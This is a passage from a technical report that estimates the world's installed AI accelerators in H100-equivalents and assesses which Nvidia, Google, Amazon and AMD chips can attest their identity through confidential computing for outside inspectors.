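| Counted chips since retired | −120,000 | −420,000 |
| Uncounted early A100s still in service | +380,000 | +140,000 |
| Estimated number in service | 1,280,000 | 740,000 |

Retirement thus offsets about two-thirds of the omission at the end of 2025 and more than all of it a year later. This result depends heavily on the assumed lifetimes, which are disputed. But on either date the error is less than 0.1 million H100e, which changes a global share by less than half a percentage point.

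Other retirements matter even less for now, because sales have grown so fast. The chips Epoch AI counts from 2022, across all makers, total 0.28 million H100e, about 1.4 percent of the stock at the end of 2025.

### Other gaps in the count

Chips that are delivered but not yet running are a bigger problem. Epoch AI tries to count accelerators that are ready to install, but operators may need months to rack and power them. Makers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, 22 percent of Epoch AI's count of all sales to date. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year. The chips still waiting would nearly all be recent models, so a share based on running chips would give older generations more weight.

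Nvidia also sells less powerful data-center GPUs such as the L40, which it released in early 2023. Epoch AI has little information about these GPUs and sets their sales to zero. Its model counts their revenue as Hopper revenue and so converts it into H100s that were never sold. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to 3 billion for 2023, which at that year's H100 prices would add about 65,000 to 100,000 H100s to the count. The count excludes gaming and workstation GPUs, though some people use them for AI.

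The count also leaves out several makers of AI accelerators. In March 2026, Meta disclosed that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 accelerators in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory and probably missed that target. The start-ups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova also sell AI chips.

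Epoch AI thinks that chips from the makers it doesn't track provide less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power in total. If the share were 10 percent, the table would be missing about 2.3 million H100e. This estimate is less certain than those for the large makers because it rests partly on the supply of components such as high-bandwidth memory and partly on Epoch AI's general knowledge of the industry. The gap may also be growing, since CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip.

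The count starts in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, later than for Nvidia. Epoch AI believes that Amazon, AMD and Huawei together accounted for less than 10 percent of production at the start of 2024 and a smaller share before that. Because the whole industry was also much smaller then, their earlier chips would add little to the total.

### The stock at the end of 2025, and since

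The final table gives the stock on December 31, 2025. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates by chip end on October 26, 2025, for Nvidia, on November 2 for Google and in September for AMD, so the rest of the year has to be estimated. Dividing Epoch AI's figures for fourth-quarter spending on each Nvidia model by the prices above gives about 420,000 B200s, 740,000 B300s and 24,000 H100s and H200s, or 2.97 million H100e in total. Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 2.96 million for the quarter, so the arithmetic is at least consistent, though the chart probably draws on Epoch AI's data too.

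The chart also shows 976,000 H100e for Google and 226,000 for AMD in the same quarter. The spending figures imply about 0.4 million TPU v6e chips for Google, and the table assigns the rest of Google's computing power to the v7. It assigns all of AMD's fourth-quarter sales to the MI350 series, which already made up most of AMD's sales in the previous quarter. The Trainium2 row uses Amazon's figure of 1.4 million.

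The rows add up to 20.5 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's total of about 20 million. The ranges for individual chips mostly come from summing Epoch AI's quarterly 90 percent intervals, with the same percentage width applied to the added months. Summing the intervals assumes that every quarter's error runs in the same direction. That is reasonable if the error comes from a wrong price assumption, but otherwise it makes the ranges somewhat too wide. In the total, errors in the estimates for different makers should partly cancel. If those errors are independent, the total's range is about 18 to 23 million. This range covers errors in the estimates but not the gaps described above.

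The stock has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI updated its sales database on November 24, 2026, and reported that autumn that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If quarterly sales kept growing at that rate from 4.5 million H100e in late 2025, cumulative sales would have reached roughly 42 million by the end of September 2026. Epoch AI also reported 2.6-fold annual growth in 8-bit computing power. If that figure refers to the whole stock, it gives almost the same total, because cumulative sales a year earlier were about 16 million.

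Roughly half of the world's AI computing power in late 2026 may have come from chips sold that year. Most of Nvidia's additions were probably Blackwell GPUs, since Epoch AI notes that the company had recognized no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Google's additions were also large. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e and twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter.

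**Cumulative sales of AI accelerators through December 31, 2025**

| Chip | Units (millions) | H100e per chip | Total H100e (millions) | Range (millions H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 (from 2022) | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.42 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 4.31 | 1.00 | 4.31 | 3.6–5.1 |
| Nvidia H800 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18–0.28 |
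| Nvidia B200 (includes B100) | 1.92 | 2.53 | 4.85 | 4.1–5.7 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.50 | 2.53 | 3.79 | 3.2–4.5 |
| Google TPU v4, v4i | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Google TPU v5e | 2.36 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.32–0.65 |
| Google TPU v5p | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2.40 | 0.93 | 2.23 | 1.7–2.9 |
| Google TPU v7 | 0.31 | 2.33 | 0.73 | 0.3–1.1 |
| Amazon Trainium1, Inferentia | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.04–0.19 |
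| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.85–1.04 |
| AMD MI250X, MI300 series, MI325X | 0.74 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.64–1.21 |
| AMD MI350 series | 0.15 | 2.38 | 0.35 | 0.25–0.48 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.16–0.28 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.41–0.62 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.04 | No interval |
| **Total** | **20.8** | **0.98** | **20.5** | **18–23** |

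## Which Nvidia chips can attest, and under what conditions

Nvidia's GPUs supply about two-thirds of installed AI computing power, so the global share depends largely on them. Outside parties can't verify the A100 and A800 because Nvidia never released the tools to attest them. They can verify Hopper GPUs only in confidential computing (CC) mode, but Blackwell and Rubin GPUs can also attest in ordinary operation. Full CC depends on the server around the GPU, and Nvidia's published statements leave unclear whether Grace-Blackwell racks, which hold most B200s, support full CC.

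### Hopper in CC mode

An H100 or H200 can attest in two forms of confidential computing (CC) mode, one for a single GPU and one for a whole eight-GPU server. Nvidia (2025) gives the requirements for both in its August CC release notes.

In the single-GPU form, each GPU serves one confidential virtual machine, which the server's processor isolates from the rest of the host. The GPU cannot read that machine's protected memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in an area of shared memory called a "bounce buffer." The GPU then copies the data from there and decrypts it. The August 2025 release let a server run several of these virtual machines at once, but each can still have only one GPU, so a program can't spread its work over several GPUs.

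The eight-GPU form is called Protected PCIe, after the link between the processor and each GPU. It gives one virtual machine all the GPUs in an HGX server, Nvidia's standard eight-GPU design, and the four switch chips that connect them. It encrypts data on the PCIe link but not the data that GPUs send to each other. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it works only in air-cooled HGX Hopper servers, so owners of liquid-cooled ones can use only the single-GPU form.

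| Requirement (August 2025) | Single GPU | Protected PCIe |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per virtual machine | 1 | 8 |
| Processor | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV |
| Nvidia driver in the release | 580.65.06 | 580.65.06 |
| Minimum H100 and H200 firmware | HGX Hopper 1.8.0 | HGX Hopper 1.8.0 |
| Linux kernel | 6.12 (Intel), 6.11 or later (AMD) | 6.12 (Intel), 6.11 or later (AMD) |

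When Nvidia made Protected PCIe generally available, it required slightly older software, namely a driver from the r570 series and firmware 1.7.0. Nvidia does not support downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier, according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*.

Neither form suits a large training cluster. Both are incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without copying it through CPU memory. In Protected PCIe, the operator also has to restart the virtual machine to get new encryption keys, and an application crashes if it uses up the counter values the encryption needs. Turning on CC mode takes only a settings change and a reset, but these limits give a company training a model across hundreds of servers good reasons to leave it off.

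The processor requirement excludes some servers. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists hardware for confidential containers, which are software packages that each run inside a protected virtual machine. The list includes AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. Intel launched Emerald Rapids in December 2023, about a year after the H100 reached the market. Intel-based H100 servers built before then use an older processor that isn't on the list, and their GPUs may fail the full-CC test.

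However, the container list is not exhaustive. The example of a validated server in Nvidia's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* uses AMD EPYC 9555 processors, which are a generation newer than Genoa and missing from it. Nvidia also warns there that "support status changes quickly." A platform may therefore be missing because Nvidia hasn't yet tested it with the container software, rather than because it cannot run CC.

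### The H800 and H20

Nvidia designed the H800, and later the H20, to comply with US limits on exports to China. Both support single-GPU CC mode. The August 2025 release notes list minimum firmware versions for both chips in the same table as the software for verifying attestation reports. CC depends on attestation, which requires a device identity key, so both chips presumably have one.

Nvidia is less clear about whether the H800 and H20 support Protected PCIe. It gives only one firmware requirement for it, with the same version number as the H100 and H200 firmware. The H800 and H20 use differently numbered firmware, so the requirement may not apply to them. Nvidia doesn't say whether a server with eight H20s can use Protected PCIe, and its container list includes neither chip.

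This gap has little effect on the global estimate because the two chips supply less than 2 percent of the installed computing power. It would have more effect on an estimate for China alone. Nvidia is also still selling Hopper products there. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that it shipped $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, but doesn't name the models. Any H20s or H200s among them could attest in CC mode, but Nvidia's monitoring service would not attest them.

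### Why the monitoring service attests Blackwell but not Hopper

Blackwell and Rubin GPUs pass the ordinary-operation test because of that monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Its agent attests them only outside CC mode. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, which explains how to install the agent on several versions of Linux, doesn't list a processor with TDX or SEV, or a confidential virtual machine, among the prerequisites. A Blackwell GPU in CC mode can still attest through the confidential-computing procedure.

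The agent gets its evidence through Nvidia's general attestation software, which the installer adds automatically. When Nvidia announced the service, it said it planned to publish the agent's code as a working example for customers who wanted to build their own monitoring tools. An inspector could therefore write a separate program to collect evidence from a Blackwell GPU during normal work. Checking that evidence would still require Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

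Nvidia gives no reason for excluding Hopper. Perhaps Hopper GPUs cannot produce a report while CC mode is off, or perhaps they can and Nvidia has chosen not to build and support the feature for an older product. A missing key can't be the reason, because Nvidia puts one in every H100. A difference in the reports is also unlikely, because the two generations share one attestation procedure and, according to Nvidia, return results in the same format.

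Nvidia's published procedure suggests that Hopper does need CC mode to attest. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the operator first enables the mode and resets the GPU, which then starts with its protections on. The driver and GPU next agree on encryption keys for their session, and attestation follows. The Fleet Intelligence agent couldn't enable CC mode because it can only read data from a GPU, not change its settings.

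If only the firmware prevents Hopper from issuing a report outside CC mode, Nvidia could remove the restriction with an update, but an update would not help if the hardware makes the signing key or the boot measurements available only in CC mode.

A developer setting called DevTools mode provides some evidence on this. It keeps CC's encryption on but restores the performance counters. According to the August 2025 release notes, a verifier can clearly identify a GPU in this mode, and attestation fails. This suggests the GPU still sends a report and the verifier rejects it because of the GPU's settings. If so, a Hopper GPU can produce a report with at least one of the usual protections off. Whether it can do so with all of them off is unknown.

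Nvidia could therefore plausibly release a firmware update that lets Hopper GPUs attest in ordinary operation, but it hasn't promised one. Hopper GPUs supplied about 23 percent of the installed computing power at the end of 2025, so updating all of them would raise the share that can attest in ordinary operation by about 23 percentage points.

Without an update, an operator could still switch a Hopper server into CC mode for a scheduled check and switch it back afterward. Each check would interrupt the server's work and show only that the GPUs were present at that time. Nvidia supports CC mode only on servers with suitable processors. On other servers, an inspector might have to move each GPU to a supported machine to check it, and reading the GPU's label would be simpler.

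### Blackwell in HGX servers

Nvidia sells Blackwell GPUs mainly in two kinds of system. HGX servers combine eight GPUs with Intel or AMD CPUs, as in the Hopper generation, while Grace-Blackwell racks use Nvidia's own CPUs. The GPUs are closely related, but the evidence that the system supports full CC is much stronger for HGX servers.

Single-GPU CC on the HGX B200 became generally available with the August 2025 release, which required firmware 1.2.0. Blackwell can also encrypt the traffic between up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Protected PCIe on Hopper leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur described Blackwell's eight-GPU mode in the same month as the release, but the release notes listed only the single-GPU mode for Blackwell. Nvidia's container list now includes both.

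At least one company, the AI cloud provider Corvex, says it has put the eight-GPU mode into service. In March 2026, it announced a production deployment on HGX B200 systems with encrypted links between the GPUs (Corvex, 2026). The deployment uses processors with Intel's TDX, and Intel's verification service checks both the processors and the GPUs. The announcement is a press release, but it is consistent with Intel's documentation, which lists the B200 for single-GPU and multi-GPU attestation.

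The bounce buffer is a main reason CC slows these servers, because every transfer between processor and GPU needs an extra copy. Blackwell GPUs can avoid it if the processor supports two newer standards: TDISP, which extends the protected environment to the GPU, and IDE, which encrypts the link in hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur presented this as a future option for the B100 and B200. If this approach becomes common, operators will have less reason to leave CC mode off.

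Nvidia's documents conflict on the HGX B300. An early draft of Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, from about April 2026, lists it for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, but the released list omits it. In July 2026, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* named the HGX B300 among the products with CC built into the hardware and said that it supports CC across up to eight GPUs. Nvidia has also measured how much CC mode slows a language model on an HGX B300, so the feature must work on it. The omission probably concerns the container software, and the B300 belongs among the chips that can pass the full-CC test in a suitable server.

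### The Grace-Blackwell racks

A GB200 or GB300 NVL72 rack contains 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace processors. Grace uses Arm cores, so it has neither Intel's TDX nor AMD's SEV, one of which Nvidia requires for CC on Hopper and Blackwell. Unless Nvidia has added another way to protect data in the processor, these racks cannot pass the full-CC test, even if their GPUs support CC.

The other three tests are less of a problem. A GPU in one of these racks has Blackwell's fused key, and Nvidia excludes no Blackwell GPU from attestation in Fleet Intelligence based on the processor it is attached to. Nvidia also publishes an Arm version of the agent, and nothing in the installation instructions suggests that it is only for Rubin racks, whose Vera processors are also Arm-based. The racks therefore very likely pass the ordinary-operation test, and with it the outside check. Nvidia could confirm this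 by naming the GB200 and GB300 in its attestation documentation.

Several of Nvidia's statements suggest that the racks lack full CC:

- **The container list.** Nvidia includes neither the GB200 nor the GB300, and all the processors on the list come from Intel or AMD.
- **The launch of Rubin.** In January 2026, Nvidia's Dion Harris said that the CC feature of the new Vera processor allowed the Vera Rubin rack to offer the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment," meaning an isolated and attested environment covering a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports the remark. If Vera Rubin was first, the Grace-Blackwell racks that came before it did not offer such an environment.
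- **The wording for Blackwell.** In Nvidia's *Hardware Infrastructure*, the company attributes CC to "selected Blackwell products," which implies that some Blackwell products don't have it.

The evidence that the GB200 supports confidential computing (CC) is weaker. In *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer learned that the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, does not support CC, and asked whether the same was true of all Grace-Blackwell chips, including the GB200. The reply was that the limitation was "specific to the GB10," the chip in the Spark. This implies that the GB200 does support CC, but the reply gives no driver, firmware version or instructions, and may refer only to what the GPU can do.

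*Secure AI*, a page from the server maker Supermicro, advertises confidential computing on both the HGX B300 and the GB300 NVL72 rack. But Supermicro says that Intel TDX or AMD SEV provides the processor's part of the protection, and the GB300 rack uses Grace processors instead. The description therefore fits only the HGX B300, and Supermicro may have extended it to the rack by mistake.

Nvidia's main page about confidential computing doesn't resolve the conflict either. Nvidia says there that the feature works across the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms, and refers readers elsewhere for supported configurations. That description would be accurate even if HGX servers were the only Blackwell systems that supported the feature.

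Both sets of statements could be true if Grace-Blackwell offers CC for a single GPU or server, since the "first" refers to a whole rack. But that would still require protecting data in Grace's memory, and Nvidia has not published instructions for doing so.

A newer Nvidia product, Confidential Bare Metal, makes it harder to tell from the processor alone whether a system qualifies. The customer takes over the entire server and runs its software directly on it, instead of renting a protected virtual machine. In its documentation, Nvidia describes the customer's host software and administrators as trusted and says the infrastructure owner is kept out. Since the owner has no software on the server to guard against, the processor might not need to isolate virtual machines as TDX and SEV do. If so, Grace racks could qualify.

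But the owner still has physical access, and one of Nvidia's stated goals for CC is to stop people from reading data with devices attached to a server's memory or PCIe connections. The data in Grace's memory would therefore probably still need some protection. Nvidia doesn't list GPU models in either of its descriptions of Confidential Bare Metal, so it hasn't confirmed that the ​mode covers GB200 or GB300 racks.

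Grace-Blackwell racks probably don't support full CC today, at least not in a form that Nvidia documents for customers. But there is enough chance of limited or recent support that they should be classified as "unknown" rather than "no."

The uncertainty matters because Blackwell supplied about 42 percent of the installed computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia doesn't publish the fraction of Blackwell GPUs that it ships in racks. Epoch AI assumes that most B200s are in Grace-Blackwell systems, but that is not a precise figure and doesn't cover the B300. If racks hold 60 percent of all Blackwell GPUs, the unresolved part is about 25 percent of the world's AI computing power, and if they hold 80 percent, it is about 34 percent. The uncertainty doesn't affect the ordinary-operation share, provided that the racks can attest through Fleet Intelligence.

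### Rubin, the RTX PRO 6000 and the L40

Rubin has the strongest advertised support. Nvidia lists Vera Rubin among the platforms that Fleet Intelligence can attest. It also says confidential computing covers the full Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors in one protected domain. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection among them. The rack doesn't depend on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV because Nvidia built confidential computing into Vera.

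Observer reports that these racks are already in service at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud. Nvidia's Ian Buck said in December 2026 that the company was producing more than 1,000 a month, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. That is at least 72,000 GPUs a month. Rubin's effect on the global share will therefore grow quickly, although the installed base at the end of 2025 contained no Rubin GPUs.

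Nvidia had not added Rubin to the released container list, so customers may not yet have every kind of CC that Nvidia advertises for the rack. Nvidia also offers an eight-GPU server, the HGX Rubin NVL8, that uses Intel or AMD processors. Full CC on that server will probably depend on the processor, as it does for HGX Blackwell.

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition is a less powerful card for running AI models and for graphics. It gained single-GPU CC in the August 2025 release. Its memory chips are separate from the GPU, so it also encrypts the data it sends to them. Nvidia's example of a validated CC server contains eight of these cards. The Fleet Intelligence agent should be able to attest them in ordinary operation because they are Blackwell GPUs, but Nvidia's instructions for the agent do not name the card.

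The L40 and similar cards belong to the Ada Lovelace generation, which Nvidia sold alongside Hopper. Nvidia doesn't list them as supporting confidential computing, and Fleet Intelligence doesn't support them even for monitoring. They almost certainly fail the outside check, although they might contain a key that no released software uses. The installed-base table leaves out both the L40 and the RTX PRO 6000, so neither affects the calculation.

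### Results by model

In the table below, "documented" means Nvidia has published the result for the product or its generation. "Inferred" means the result follows from what Nvidia has published about closely related products or features. A "yes" for full CC applies only when the GPU is in a server that supports full CC.

| Model | Key | Outside check | Ordinary operation | Full CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
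| A100, A800 | Unknown | No (documented) | No (documented) | No (documented) |
| H100, H200 | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) | No (documented) | Yes (documented) |
| H800, H20 | Yes (inferred) | Yes (documented) | No (documented) | Yes for one GPU (documented); unknown for eight |
| B200 in HGX servers | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) |
| B300 in HGX servers | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) |
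| GB200 and GB300 racks | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Unknown |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes (inferred) | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (documented) |
| L40 and similar cards | Unknown | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |

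## Chips from Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and other makers

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, install them in their own data centers and certify the security hardware themselves. They can therefore check their fleets with a root of trust that nobody else can use. An inspector needs a root of trust whose reports an outsider can verify. That depends on the chip and on who issues the certificates, publishes the expected values and runs the verifier.

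This distinction determines how to count the largest groups of chips outside Nvidia's. Google and Amazon document attestation in which a separate security chip or the cloud's own control software provides the proof, and neither company describes a signature by the accelerator. AMD and Huawei sell accelerators to other companies, as Nvidia does, but it is unknown whether those chips can attest.

### A root of trust that only the owner can use

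Private AI Compute is a Google cloud service that runs Gemini models for phone features too demanding for the phone itself. Google designed it so that its own staff can't read users' data, and checks each server before any data reaches it. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how this works for servers with TPUs:

1. At the factory, Google installs keys tied to Titan, its own security chip.
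2. The server uses these keys to attest its software, from the first changeable code up to the operating system.
3. Google's systems compare the evidence with Google's internal reference values.
4. If the values match, Google gives the server the credentials it needs to join the service.

The phone connects to a front-end server with an AMD processor and doesn't check the TPU server's evidence. The front-end server trusts the TPU server because Google's systems have approved it.

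*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) is a review of Google's Private AI Compute service by NCC Group, a security company that Google hired. It identifies Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to Google's servers, as the central gatekeeper. Servers accept one another because Borg Prime has checked their attestation and signed a token confirming it.

Google could defeat the protection by making Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this would take a decision by Google as an organization, and that a rogue administrator could not do it alone. They also consider Google's power unavoidable, because the TPU has to process the data unencrypted and whoever designs and builds the chip could add a hidden way to extract it.

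This design strongly protects phone users against a dishonest employee, but it does little to help an inspector count Google's TPUs. Google, the company under inspection, designs the chip, certifies its keys, sets the reference values and runs the verifier, so it could vouch for TPUs that don't exist.

Nvidia has the same powers over its GPUs, but it usually doesn't operate them. A cloud provider can't forge Nvidia's signature, so an inspector can use Nvidia's certificates to check the provider's claims. This check would be much weaker in a data center that Nvidia ran itself.

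Google publishes a hash of each Private AI Compute application in a public ledger before the application handles traffic. As of November 2025, it also planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence from the phone and the server. The service has changed since then. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory layer, and Google issued a new technical brief the same month.

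Google said the planned inspections are meant to confirm that the evidence includes only software it has endorsed. Even if the inspections have begun, they would show what software a server runs but not necessarily which TPUs it contains, and they would cover only the TPUs that serve Private AI Compute.

Apple got stronger outside checking from Google, though not for TPUs. In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, its private AI service, to Google's data centers. The servers it uses there combine Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan chip. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple keeps a ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service, and nobody can alter or delete past entries without detection.

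Apple also requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for the software attestation of any component that an attacker could use to extract user data. Google alone therefore can't vouch for such a component. Apple promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* to publish all the service's software for inspection and to give security researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

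An inspector could ask for a similar arrangement for TPUs, with a second security chip from a company other than Google. Apple could insist on its terms because it was a large customer choosing where to send its users' data, but an inspector would probably need a law or a treaty to get the same access.

### Google: where a TPU's identity sits

Titan is a separate low-power microcontroller. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, Google puts it on servers, network equipment and other data-center devices, where it identifies and measures the machine's firmware and configuration. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* shows an example motherboard with Titan and the main chip package as separate parts. Google says the factory keys for its TPU servers are "bound to Titan," so they probably prove the identity of a board or server.

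Google extended this security architecture to the TPU hardware starting with the sixth generation, the TPU v6e (Trillium). It calls the result the "Titanium Intelligence Enclave" and says its protections are comparable to a typical hardware-isolated environment's. The TPU may therefore contain some security hardware of its own. But Google doesn't say that each TPU has a private key, so whether the v6e and v7 pass the key test is undocumented. The same is true of earlier TPUs, which predate the extension.

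The A100's external security chip did not count toward the key test, so Titan cannot count either. The practical effect depends on where Titan sits. If it is on the same board as the TPU, an operator would have to remove the TPU from the board to separate the two. If it is only on the host server, one identity may cover several accelerators, and someone could replace the TPUs without changing the server's identity. In Ironwood, Google's seventh TPU generation, each host processor serves four TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

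Customers who rent TPUs can't currently use them for confidential computing (CC). TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that, according to Google's documentation, TPUs can't be attached to Confidential VMs, the protected virtual machines Google rents out. Google runs its own private service on TPUs, but customers can't get the same protection for other work.

Google plans to change this with the TPU 8tx, which it announced on November 9, 2026. The 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, a chip for training large models, but replaces Google's Arm-based Axion host processor with an AMD EPYC. Google hasn't explained the switch. Google's supported Confidential VMs all use AMD SEV or Intel TDX, so the AMD processor lets Google build on protections it already offers.

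AMD describes the 8tx in a press release as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. The system checks the accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory, so some component must hold a key that can prove the TPU's identity. If the key is in the TPU silicon, ordinary 8t chips probably have it too, much as every H100 had a key before Nvidia released the software to use it. If the key is in a separate chip on the board, the 8t has one only if its boards include that chip.

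The 8tx does not yet pass the outside check. Google has published no details of how a customer would verify it, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed it as "coming soon" in mid-November 2026. The same page listed the v6e and v7 as generally available but did not describe either as supporting confidential computing.

The 8tx could also be operated by companies other than Google. A Google executive told reporters that selected customers could install it in their own data centers, and Oracle says it will offer TPUs on its cloud. Google would then certify chips held by another company, as Nvidia does today. An inspector could rely on Google's certificates with much more confidence when checking Oracle's TPUs than when checking Google's own TPUs.

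### Amazon: a signed report about a virtual machine

Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2025) has made attestation generally available for EC2 instances, the virtual machines it rents out, "including instances with AI chips and GPUs." The attestation report describes the virtual machine, and the accelerator doesn't sign it, so the product doesn't show that Trainium, Amazon's main accelerator, can attest.

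EC2 attestation uses NitroTPM, a software version of the Trusted Platform Module found in many servers. AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances* describes it as a virtual device provided by Nitro, the system of hardware and software that isolates AWS customers from one another. The process works as follows:

1. The customer builds a machine image, which is a complete copy of the operating system and software that the instance will run, and records the hashes it should produce.
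2. When the instance starts, NitroTPM records hashes of what it actually loads.
3. On request, NitroTPM puts the hashes in an attestation document, and the Nitro Hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, signs it.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the customer's list.

According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, an instance's attestation document can prove to any party that the instance is running only trusted software, drivers and boot processes. AWS also publishes instructions for outside parties to build their own verifiers. Attestation on AWS is therefore more open than Google's November 2025 procedure, in which Google did the checking itself.

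AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* places the root of trust inside the Nitro system, so trust still starts with Amazon. Two of the recorded values cover the earliest boot code, which AWS controls. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that these values stay constant so that AWS can update that code safely. A customer therefore can't detect such an update by comparing those values across documents.

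As with a physical TPM, this evidence covers accelerators only indirectly. The driver can report how many Trainium chips it finds, but the hypervisor controls which devices the virtual machine can see, so that report is only as reliable as AWS's assurance that those devices are real.

An AWS attestation document is poor evidence about the accelerator in an instance. AWS's older P4 instances, for example, contain A100 GPUs, which outsiders can't verify. AWS's announcement doesn't exclude P4 instances, but if one can produce an attestation document, it does so without any proof from the A100s. A document from a Trainium instance has the same limitation unless Trainium adds its own signature, and AWS doesn't describe one.

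NitroTPM's usefulness to an inspector depends on who is being inspected. If a regulator wants to check what an AI company runs on rented Trainium chips, AWS is a third party, and the company can't forge a document that the Nitro Hypervisor signs. If the regulator instead wants to know how many Trainium chips Amazon owns, Amazon controls both the chips and the signature. Chips that Amazon hasn't rented out would also produce no customer documents.

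Amazon has given other good reasons to trust Nitro to keep customers' data private, but none of them gives a Trainium chip an identity that it can prove. AWSInsider (2024) quotes Amazon's claim that no Amazon employee has any way to access customers' data on Nitro instances, including those with Trainium and its smaller relative, Inferentia. AWS (2026) lists an independent review of Nitro's security in 2023 and a new isolation engine in 2026, with formal verification of the barriers between virtual machines.

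Customers also have to prepare for attestation. AWS provides no ready-made Linux image with NitroTPM enabled, and its *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* tells customers to configure their own. A regulator could not assume that instances already in service can produce the attestation document.

All four tests are therefore undocumented for Trainium and Inferentia. The instance-level check works outside Nvidia's CC mode and without Intel TDX, but Trainium still doesn't pass the ordinary-operation test, because a chip must first pass the outside-check test and the attestation document doesn't identify the chip.

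### AMD: a processor that can check devices

AMD makes both server processors and Instinct accelerators, and the evidence about the processors is much better. SEV, AMD's protection for confidential virtual machines, originally covered the processor and its memory. In a white paper, AMD describes an extension, SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO), that lets these virtual machines work directly with outside devices such as accelerators or network cards.

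The virtual machine first retrieves the device's identity and configuration over a secure channel. If it accepts the device as trusted, the two can exchange data directly in the virtual machine's private memory, without a bounce buffer. The device must follow TDISP, which requires it to keep the virtual machine's data away from the host's software.

Kardashevskiy (2024) describes the sequence in more detail in *SEV TIO*, a set of slides for Linux developers. The host's operating system first connects the device, and AMD's security processor communicates with the device over an encrypted channel. The system stores the device's certificates and measurements. The host then locks the device's configuration and binds the device to a virtual machine, which validates it before using it.

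SEV-TIO can request a certificate, but the device still needs a key that its maker has certified. AMD's processors could therefore support full CC with another company's accelerator, as they are due to do with Google's TPU 8tx, whether or not AMD's own accelerators support it. AMD's page about confidential AI describes extending protection from processors to accelerators as a key challenge and TDISP as the shared protocol for solving it. Neither that description nor the white paper's account of the host shows that an Instinct chip can complete the exchange.

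The results for the MI300, MI350 and MI400 series are therefore unknown on all four tests. AMD could resolve this by publishing the root certificate, reference values and firmware version that an outside verifier needs for each series. Because AMD mostly sells Instinct chips to other companies, its certificates would be about as useful to an inspector as Nvidia's.

### Huawei and Cambricon: who would certify the keys

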